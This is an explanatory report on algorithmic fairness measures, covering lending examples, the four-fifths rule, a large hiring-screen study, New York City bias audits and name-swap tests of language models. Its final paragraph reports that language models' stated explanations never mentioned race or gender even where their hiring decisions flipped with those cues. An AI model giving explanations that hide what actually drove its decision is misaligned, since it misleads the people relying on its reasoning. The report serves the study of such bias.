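# Observational and ground-truth measures of algorithmic bias, and why fairness metrics conflict

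## Predictions, true outcomes and the two kinds of bias measure

Algorithmic bias is a systematic and objectionable difference in how a computer model treats groups of people, such as women and men or members of different races. The question arises wherever predictions guide decisions about individuals, as when banks grant loans, employers screen applicants, and courts decide whom to detain before trial. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistics for detecting such differences, under names like "fairness metric" and "bias measure". Some of these need only the model's inputs, its outputs and each person's group. Others also need the true outcome that the model was built to predict, such as whether an applicant would have repaid a loan. An auditor who lacks the true outcomes can use only the first kind, and a model that does well on a measure of one kind can do badly on a measure of the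 other.

### From an applicant's details to a decision

Lending is a convenient example because both the prediction and the decision are simple. The lender has a set of facts about each applicant, called *features* and written X. The German Credit Dataset, a file of 1,000 loan records that fairness researchers often use, has 20 features for each applicant, including credit history, loan size and purpose, employment and age. A model uses the features to compute a *score*, S, which in the simplest case estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender then makes a *decision*, D, approving everyone whose score is above a chosen *threshold* and rejecting the rest.

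Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, trained an ordinary statistical model on the German records and used one applicant as an example. "Alice" is 22 and wants to borrow 1,567 marks to buy a television. The model estimated an 88% probability that she was a good credit risk, so it classed her as good.

The lender chooses the threshold based on what mistakes cost. If approving a defaulter costs as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, the cheapest policy is to approve anyone more likely than not to repay, a threshold of one half. The two costs are rarely equal. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) assume for illustration that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. A loan then breaks even only when the chance of repayment reaches six in seven, or about 86%.

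*Group* membership, G, may or may not be among the features. Comparing groups requires knowing G even when the lender has deliberately kept it out of the model.

The *true outcome*, Y, is the fact that the model is meant to predict. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe the lender's task as predicting whether a person will repay a loan if the lender grants one. Y therefore has a value even for applicants whom the lender turns away, although nobody observes it. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members for whom Y is positive, which here means the share who would repay.

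A dataset contains *recorded outcomes*, also called labels. "Would repay" is too vague to record, since borrowers may pay late or pay only part of what they owe. The US Federal Reserve data that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan analyze instead record whether a person fell 90 days or more behind on an account, or acquired a new collection or public-record entry, within a certain period. Recorded outcomes can be wrong or missing, but the example below assumes that they are correct and known for every applicant.

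### Two groups of a thousand applicants

A lender scores 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 600 applicants would repay, and in group B, 400 would, so the repayment base rates are 60% and 40%. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. These are whole populations, so there is no sampling error.

| | Would repay | Would default | All |
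|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 480 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 560 |
| Group A, refused | 120 (false negatives) | 320 (true negatives) | 440 |
| Group B, approved | 320 (true positives) | 120 (false positives) | 440 |
| Group B, refused | 80 (false negatives) | 480 (true negatives) | 560 |

For each group, the table sorts people by decision and true outcome, which gives four counts. "Positive" and "negative" describe the decision, and "true" and "false" describe whether it was right. A false negative is therefore someone the lender refused who would have repaid. Nearly every group measure of bias compares a ratio of these counts between the two groups.

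| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B | Needs true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | would repay ÷ all | 60% | 40% | yes |
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all | 56% | 44% | no |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 80% | 80% | yes |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 20% | 20% | yes |
| Positive predictive value | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 85.7% | 72.7% | yes |
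| Negative predictive value | refused defaulters ÷ all refused | 72.7% | 85.7% | yes |

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the number of approved applicants who repay. The true positive rate divides this by the number of applicants who would repay, and is the figure a creditworthy applicant cares about. The positive predictive value divides it by the number of applicants who got a loan, and is closer to what the lender wants to know.

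Here, "positive" always means repayment or approval. Work on credit risk often makes default the positive class, in which case a "false positive" is a sound borrower whom the model has flagged as a risk. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this inversion a frequent source of confusion. It affects any comparison between a paper on lending and one on a subject such as criminal justice, where the "positive" prediction is usually that a defendant will offend again.

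### What approvals alone can reveal

An *output-only measure* is a bias measure that can be computed from a model's inputs, its outputs and people's group membership. A *ground-truth measure* also requires each person's true outcome. In the example, the auditor with an output-only measure sees 560 approvals in group A and 440 in group B. The selection rates therefore differ by 12 percentage points, so the lender violates *demographic parity*, the requirement that selection rates be equal. The auditor with a ground-truth measure can also split the approvals by true outcome, into 480 and 80 in group A and 320 and 120 in group B.

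The split matters because different lending practices can produce the same totals. Suppose a second lender treats group A exactly as the first one does and also approves 440 people in group B, but knows so little about them that only 200 would repay. In group B, the true positive rate drops from 80% to 50%, so half of the creditworthy people go without a loan, and the false positive rate rises from 20% to 40%. The selection rates are still 56% and 44%, so comparing them cannot distinguish the two lenders.

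A short identity explains why. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Then

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

For the first lender this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 in group A and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 in group B. The selection rate combines the base rate with the approval rates for repayers and defaulters, and these three quantities cannot be recovered from the selection rate alone. The first lender's 12-point gap comes entirely from the base rates, because it treats repayers the same in both groups, and likewise defaulters. The second lender's gap is just as large, but it arises partly because the lender is worse at judging group B.

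Real records show the same effect. Verma and Rubin compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women in the German data, which contain no single women. Their model predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. On selection rates alone, this gap looks like a mild tilt toward men, and a lender who wanted to fix it would need the recorded outcomes to find its source. The model classed 86% of each sex as good among applicants with a good credit record, and 70% of the men and 55% of the women as good among those with a bad record. Most of the six-point gap therefore came from the difference among applicants with bad records, and little of it from the somewhat larger share of men with good records.

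Output-only measures remain in use because true outcomes are often unavailable. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that an auditor in hiring or credit scoring usually has the input features, the protected attributes and the resulting ranking, but not the model's internal scoring function. The auditor cannot tell from this information who would have repaid a loan. A lender can also compute a selection rate the day it makes its decisions, years before the last loan falls due.

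Measures that use true outcomes can still conflict with each other. The first lender's true positive and false positive rates are equal between the groups, a condition called *equalized odds*, so it passes one ground-truth test. It fails another because approved applicants from group A are more likely to repay than approved applicants from group B. Since the groups have different base rates, any lender with imperfect predictions will face some conflict of this kind.

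Researchers knew about such conflicts well before machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to American work on educational and employment tests in the decade from 1966. In 1971 Richard Darlington wrote two rival definitions of a fair test as equations. One required the correlation between group and test score to equal the correlation between group and later performance. The other required it to equal the group-performance correlation divided by the score-performance correlation. Both can hold only if the score-performance correlation is 1, meaning the test predicts performance perfectly, or if group and performance are uncorrelated. By the end of the 1970s this line of research had mostly died out, with no agreement on which definition to prefer.

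### "Observational", "oblivious" and other names

The literature has no standard names for the two kinds of measure, and Mitchell and colleagues complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology" across the field. The closest published match is Verma and Rubin's grouping of statistical definitions, which separates those that use the predicted outcome from those that use both predicted and actual outcomes. This report uses the terms *output-only* and *ground-truth*.

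"Observational" has a technical sense that includes measures using true outcomes, so applying the word only to output-only measures, as some people do, invites misunderstanding. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call a criterion observational if it is a property of the *joint distribution* of features, group, score and outcome, which gives the share of people with each combination of values. Two groups, two decisions and two outcomes make eight combinations, which correspond to the eight inner cells of the lender's table. Equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal predictive values are all observational, because anyone with those eight numbers can check them.

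Observational measures leave out causes. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use "observational" in the same way and contrast observational criteria with ones that depend on how the data came about. They build on a pair of scenarios that most people would judge differently even though their joint distributions are identical. They prove that no observational criterion, even one that uses true outcomes, can generally determine whether group membership influences a prediction by an illegitimate route.

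The two scenarios come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which uses a third term, "oblivious". A property of a model is oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the true outcome, the group, and the prediction or score. This is a little narrower than "observational" because it leaves out the other features. For instance, a comparison of approval rates among applicants with the same income is observational but not oblivious. Hardt, Price and Srebro defend the restriction because the formula behind a score and the data behind the formula are often secret, which leaves outsiders with only the score to compare with outcomes and groups. An oblivious analysis therefore needs no access to the inside of the model, but it may still need data on true outcomes, such as who repaid a loan.

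Some output-only measures are not observational. *Individual fairness* is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, given some accepted measure of how similar two people are. Checking it requires no true outcomes, so it is output-only, but Kilbertus and colleagues class it as non-observational because the measure of similarity comes from outside the data. An auditor's test that changes one applicant's recorded sex and runs the model again is similar. It needs no repayment history, but it does need the model's output for an applicant who may not exist in any dataset.

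The term "ground truth" is not used consistently. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, lists statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, among the metrics that rely on ground-truth annotations. This report classes demographic parity as output-only because its formula contains no true outcome. The measure the paper favors is also output-only. It measures how strongly a model's predicted labels are associated with labels for a person's identity, and it works on images that nobody has annotated with the right answer.

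## Comparing how often each group is selected

The simplest output-only measures compare selection rates across groups. They are based on a criterion called *independence*, which a model satisfies when knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the output that person will get. US federal agencies have applied a loose version of this criterion to hiring since 1978, and New York City now requires employers to compute a selection-rate measure for their screening software.

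### Independence for decisions and for scores

For a yes-or-no decision, independence means that every group has the same selection rate:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b) for all groups a and b.

Demographic parity means that each group is selected at the same rate. In the lending example, the selection rates are 0.56 and 0.44. Real selection rates almost never match exactly, so an auditor needs to measure how far apart they are. One measure is the difference, here 12 percentage points. Another is the lower rate divided by the higher, which employment specialists call the *impact ratio*. Here it is 0.44/0.56, or 0.786.

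The difference and the ratio can rank two gaps in opposite orders. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The second employer has the larger difference (17 percentage points against 0.5), but the first has the lower ratio (0.75 against 0.81). Comparing rejection rates instead of hiring rates reverses the ratio's ranking, because the second employer rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as White applicants, while the first rejects both groups at nearly the same rate.

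Independence is more demanding for a score, because the whole distribution of S must be the same in every group. Any threshold then selects the same share of each group. Equal selection rates at one threshold, however, do not guarantee independence. Suppose that half of each group scores below 60, while the other half of group A scores 90 and the other half of group B scores 70. A threshold of 65 selects half of each group, but a threshold of 80 selects nobody from group B. Raghavan and Kim warn that an employer could choose its cutoff to equalize selection rates even though the ranking strongly favors one group. The ranking can still do harm later if managers interview from the top of the list.

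*Conditional independence* requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some stated respect W, such as education:

P(D = 1 | W = w, G = a) = P(D = 1 | W = w, G = b) for every value w.

If an employer hires half of the applicants with a degree and none of those without, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B have degrees, the selection rates are 30% and 15%, an impact ratio of 0.5. Among applicants with the same education, the employer hires both groups at the same rate. Whether that clears the employer depends on whether the job needs a degree. *Classification* warns against conditioning on the mechanism by which someone discriminates, and gives the example of an employer that demands excessive education because one group is less likely to have it. Statistics can't determine which characteristics are legitimate to condition on, so whoever chooses W has to defend the choice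 on other grounds.

### The four-fifths rule and its statistical test

The best-known threshold for unequal selection rates comes from guidelines on hiring tests that four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of that of the group with the highest rate as evidence of *adverse impact* (EEOC, 1978). The lender in the example, with a ratio of 0.786, would fail if the rule covered loans.

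The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting effort has made the pool of applicants unusual. The recruiting exception exists because a selection rate depends on who applies as well as on how the employer chooses.

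To check whether a gap could be chance, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use a standard test that divides the gap by its expected random variation:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together. If the underlying rates were equal, z would fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. Treating the lender's 2,000 applicants as a sample gives z = 5.4, which is far too large to attribute to chance. With 50 applicants in each group and the same two selection rates, z would be 1.2, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

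Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem of small numbers with a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would shift the adverse impact to men. As they note, the same rates are more meaningful at a firm with 100 applicants of each sex, although even there z is only 1.6. With very large samples, by contrast, the significance test flags differences too small to matter.

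The four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination. In US courts, according to Raghavan and Kim, a plaintiff must first show, usually with a significance test, that an employer's practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well. Similarly, under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose test has adverse impact must generally *validate* it, for instance with data showing that test scores predict job performance. The courts and the guidelines thus use an output-only measure to determine who must produce evidence about outcomes.

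The rule's future is uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put this branch of discrimination law under scrutiny. The guidelines were still in the Code of Federal Regulations on June 16, 2026, according to the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

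### One pair of selection rates, two explanations

A significance test can rule out luck as the explanation for a gap without identifying the actual cause. In the original lending example, the gap came entirely from the difference in base rates, since the lender approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. The table below has the same 560 and 440 approvals but assumes that 500 people in each group would repay.

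| | Would repay | Would default | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 430 | 130 | 560 |
| Group A, refused | 70 | 370 | 440 |
| Group B, approved | 370 | 70 | 440 |
| Group B, refused | 130 | 430 | 560 |

In this scenario, the groups are equally creditworthy, but the lender holds group B to a stricter standard. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 86% of group A and 74% of group B. Among those who would default, it approves 26% of group A and 14% of group B. The 12-point gap in overall approval rates comes entirely from this difference in standards.

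The impact ratio is 0.786 and z is 5.4 in both worlds, so collecting more approvals and refusals would never distinguish them. But the remedies differ. In the second world, the lender could close the gap by approving 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. In the first world, the lender already does this, and could equalize selection rates only by treating equally creditworthy people differently depending on their group, or by no longer distinguishing repayers from defaulters at all.

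### Four million job applications

The largest independent study of selection rates in algorithmic hiring shows both the value and the limits of these measures. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a recommendation. Applicants who scored below 0.5 were unlikely to advance.

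Across all applications combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants relative to White applicants is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases to 5%. That left 82 positions (10.6%). After the same correction, the counts were 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) for Asian applicants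 and 4 of 877 for White applicants. Differences between the sexes were much rarer.

The affected positions were popular. They received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone forward. These figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who reported their race.

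Pooling hid the pattern because positions without a gap diluted those with one. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, each with 100 White and 100 Black applicants. For the first job it recommends 60 White and 40 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. For the second it recommends 60 White and 62 Black applicants. The pooled rates are 60% and 51%, so the ratio rises to 0.85 and the vendor passes. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel entirely. One example in the study is a vendor that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, but recommends men and women at the same overall rate. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid the problem in every group except architecture and engineering.

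The pooled figure is hard to defend as the right one. It describes the vendor's business as a whole, but people apply for particular jobs, and the 1978 guidelines likewise refer to the selection process "for a job".

The records also show that some applicants were not recommended for any position they applied to, a harm that comparisons between groups cannot detect. This happened to 4% of the people who applied to ten positions, more than expected if each position had judged applicants independently. For comparison, the researchers analyzed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The rate of universal rejection in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce. They also had pymetrics rerun 939 real applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models, but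 people do not apply everywhere. When the simulation restricted applicants to a more realistic range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The study could not test whether the scores predict success at work, because it had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models identified good ones. The 82 positions could therefore resemble either of the two lending worlds, or some mixture. Under US law, adverse impact can still be sufficient grounds for opening an investigation. But no one can conclude from these data alone that the models passed over Black applicants who would have done the job as well as the people they recommended.

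### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor compare groups' selection rates before they use an *automated employment decision tool*. Such a tool is software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. The audit must have taken place within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

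*Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, sets out the required calculations. If the tool makes selections, the auditor computes each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate among the groups. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor uses the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The median may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. A firm that interviews only the top 5% could have equal scoring rates and still interview almost nobody from one group.

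The required calculations don't involve job performance, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do very well on them. The city also sets no passing mark, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, has set no standard of statistical significance. The department explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no particular action whatever an audit finds, though other discrimination laws still apply.

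The same guidance lets an auditor pool data from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of job. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. In a worked example with pooled data from the city's rules, the tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of White applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. The pymetrics data show that individual employers can have serious gaps despite a pooled ratio like this. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) calls the calculations consistent with the federal guidelines. The arithmetic matches, but Bommasani and colleagues argue that merging positions departs from the federal practice of examining each job, and recommend that auditors report each position separately.

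Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, from the period up to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other 98% did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software counts as a decision tool. In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one.

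The published audits vary widely in quality. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but this is weak evidence of bias because an audit may compare more than a dozen groups, some of them tiny. A clearer problem is that 54% contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Some auditors had no real applicants to work with, so they invented some and gave them scores from a random-number generator. Those results don't measure what the software does to job seekers.

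Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 has been weak. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the period from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's December 2025 report judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticized its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city had found one.

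### Objections to demographic parity

Many researchers have rejected demographic parity as a definition of fairness because of two objections, which Hardt and colleagues credit to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. The first is that a decision maker can satisfy demographic parity by choosing well in one group and badly in another. Suppose a lender approves 500 people in each group of the original example. It studies group A's applications closely, and 450 of the borrowers repay. It picks group B's borrowers at random, and since 40% of that group would repay, only 200 do. The selection rates are equal, but the lender has passed over half of group B's creditworthy applicants and lent to 300 people in that group who will default.

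*Classification* points out that careless selection can harm the neglected group long after the loans are made, because it gives the group a bad track record that later decision makers may take as evidence against it. The textbook compares this to the "glass cliff", the tendency of firms to appoint women and people of color as chief executives when the firm is already struggling. Careless selection can happen without malice, since a model trained mostly on group A may be worse at judging group B. The objection shows that equal selection rates are not enough for fairness, but it leaves open whether they are one of its requirements.

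A related worry is that developers will build models to pass the test. Raghavan and Kim describe vendors that compare selection rates, remove the data fields that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until the gap is acceptable. An employer using the resulting model may never have to defend it in court, and so may never have to show that it predicts job performance. Comparing selection rates then no longer helps identify models that need closer examination. The vendor could have run more informative tests because, unlike an outside auditor, it has outcome data from training.

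The second objection is that parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A lender that knew who would repay would approve 600 people in group A and 400 in group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.667, lower than the 0.786 of the lender that makes mistakes, because the mistakes bring the two selection rates closer together. To approve 500 in each group, the perfect lender would have to refuse 100 people in group A who would repay and approve 100 in group B who would default. Those defaults would hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. The four-fifths rule only partly answers this objection, because with a base rate of 60% in group A, a perfect predictor passes only if group B's is at least 48%.

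Defenders of parity can reply that both objections depend on knowing who is qualified. Repayment is fairly concrete, but in hiring the recorded outcome may be a manager's rating or, as at pymetrics, resemblance to the people already in the job. If past discrimination shaped those records, a model that predicts them perfectly will reproduce it and still score as accurate under a ground-truth measure. Selection rates can be compared without trusting the records. *Classification* grants that many practitioners use outcomes that reflect existing injustice, and that equalizing error rates against a bad outcome variable "does no good".

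The reply is a good reason to keep looking at selection rates when the labels are suspect, but it is an incomplete defense of parity itself. Doubt about the evidence that two groups differ is not evidence that they are alike, so anyone who wants equal rates still needs a further argument, for example that the groups have an equal claim to the jobs or loans whatever the records show. The model also learned from the same suspect labels, and equalizing its selection rates changes how many people it picks from each group without making it any better at deciding which ones. *Classification* suggests that if nobody can agree on an adequate outcome to predict, the right response may be to stop using a model trained this way.

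## Changing a person's group in the input and comparing outputs

Counting approvals could not distinguish a lender whose applicants differ in creditworthiness from one that holds group B to a stricter standard. An auditor who can run the model can also submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's group, and see whether the decision changes. This method uses only the model's outputs, as selection rates do, but it examines how the model treats a particular person rather than whole groups, and the two measures can disagree completely.

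### Leaving the group out of the input

Withholding people's group from a model doesn't prevent bias when other features reveal the group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness". *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a man's Facebook data. His friends' profiles can still indicate that he is gay, and a model may pick up the pattern without anyone noticing. *Redlining*, the practice of denying loans to certain neighborhoods because their residents are poor or people of color, similarly uses an address as a proxy for race.

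Free text, such as a résumé, contains even more clues to a person's group. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line about a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. They gave these to *language models*, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that respond to written instructions called prompts. The models recommended more interviews for candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, than for candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can also signal prestige or region, as they acknowledge, but the gap shrank when they suppressed the models' internal representations of race, which suggests that race accounted for much of it.

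Some rules are designed to use such correlations. Texas guarantees a place at its state-funded universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class. Race is not one of the criteria, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that the rule promotes racial diversity only because the high schools are segregated.

Ignoring the group can also make decisions worse. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's most talented students go into finance. An employer that ignores group and recruits only from finance will get the strongest candidates from the majority and weaker ones from the minority.

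### The flip test

A *flip test* checks whether the group itself affects the output. The auditor changes the group, or a signal of it such as a name, keeps the rest of the input fixed and runs the model again. Suppose the auditor does this for n people, so that each has a version marked A and a version marked B. Let k_A be the number of people the model approves only as A, and k_B the number it approves only as B. Then

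flip rate = (k_A + k_B) / n

net gap = (k_A − k_B) / n.

The flip rate counts every changed decision. The net gap shows which group the changes favor, but flips in opposite directions cancel, so it can be zero even when many decisions change.

Two invented lenders, each with 1,000 applicants per group, show how far flip tests and selection rates can diverge.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Decisions that change with the group |
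|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode lender | 800 | 300 | 0 of 2,000 |
| Two-threshold lender | 500 | 500 | 270 of 2,000 |

The postcode lender approves everyone who lives in the north of a city and refuses everyone who lives in the south. In group A, 800 applicants live in the north, but in group B only 300 do. The impact ratio is 0.375, less than half what the four-fifths rule requires. Yet changing an applicant's recorded group never changes the decision, because the model doesn't use group as an input. Any model that omits the group passes this version of the test automatically, so an auditor learns no more from a pass than from a list of the model's inputs.

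The two-threshold lender approves applicants from group A with a credit score of at least 60 and applicants from group B with a score of at least 50. This happens to select 500 from each group, so the lender satisfies demographic parity exactly. But changing an applicant's group would reverse the decision for the 150 refused applicants in group A and the 120 approved applicants in group B who score between 50 and 59. The flip rate is 13.5%, and in every flip the applicant is approved as a member of group B and refused as a member of group A.

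A flip test detects that a model uses the group, but not why, so neither result shows whether the lender is acting fairly. The postcodes might predict repayment well, or the lender might be using them to disguise redlining. The two-threshold lender might be correcting for credit scores that understate how reliably group B repays, or it might prefer group B.

### Treating similar people similarly

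A flip test compares a person with an altered copy of the same application. Dwork and colleagues proposed a broader condition, individual fairness, that also covers pairs of different people. They start from a *similarity measure* d(x, y), which states how different persons x and y are for the task at hand. The model M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The model is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

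D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no decision with the simplest choice of D, this means two people's chances of approval may differ by no more than d. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. A strict cutoff breaks this condition whenever two people just above and just below it count as nearly alike, since one has a 100% chance and the other has none. That is why Dwork and colleagues let the model make decisions partly at random. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition but doesn't make a model useful, so they look for the most useful model that meets the condition.

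The flip test is a special case of individual fairness in which two people who differ only in their group are at distance zero. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) therefore describes individual fairness as a generalization of the causal discrimination criterion.

The approach depends on who supplies the measure d. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and do not trust the company making the decisions to supply it. They want the measure to be public and open to revision. They describe justifying the assumption that such a measure is available as one of "the most challenging aspects" of their framework.

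Comparing people across groups is the hardest part. Statistical techniques can help construct distances within a group, but comparisons between groups may need human judgment. Suppose that two university applicants have test scores of 1300 and 1400, and the lower-scoring one attended a much poorer school. A regulator that sets the distance between them to zero is treating them as equally promising, which people dispute when they argue over fair admissions. Likewise, the postcode lender passes if d treats residents of the north and south as very different borrowers, and fails if d depends only on income and debt.

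True outcomes therefore matter here too. Dwork and colleagues say that the similarity measure d should ideally express the ground truth about who is similar, or society's best approximation to it. If the regulator bases d on past repayment records, any bias in those records will carry over into the test.

Individual fairness also doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that, when no distance exceeds 1, the largest gap in selection rates that an individually fair rule can produce equals the *earthmover distance* between the groups. This is the least movement needed to turn one group's distribution into the other's, counting both how many people move and how far. Suppose that likely repayers are at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from likely defaulters, and that 60% of group A and 40% of group B are likely repayers. Making the distributions match requires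 moving 20% of one group a distance of 1, so an individually fair lender can have a gap of up to 20 percentage points. To guarantee equal rates when groups are far apart, Dwork and colleagues suggest relaxing the fairness condition for pairs from different groups while keeping it within each group.

Checking every pair is also impractical. The 2,000 applicants above make almost two million pairs, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that sampling cannot guarantee the condition for every pair.

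### Swapping names in prompts to language models

Social scientists have long sent employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes this method as widely considered a gold standard for detecting discrimination. With language models, a researcher can easily give thousands of pairs to the same decision maker. Recent studies have found gaps favoring one group, gaps favoring the other, and sometimes no gap.

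*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, built for 6,006 real entry-level US job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, answered "yes" for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. Its answer therefore changed with the name in 5.8% of pairs (the flip rate), with a net gap of 2.1 percentage points in favor of White names.

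Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between model generations and suggest that developers' later training methods caused it. But their data include only one older model, so the evidence that newer models rarely favor White names is much stronger than the evidence about older models.

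Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps in the same direction, but only with certain prompts. They changed the names on real résumés and instructed models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates. Across all conditions, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favored Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's text made little difference. The models' explanations of their decisions never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had flipped.

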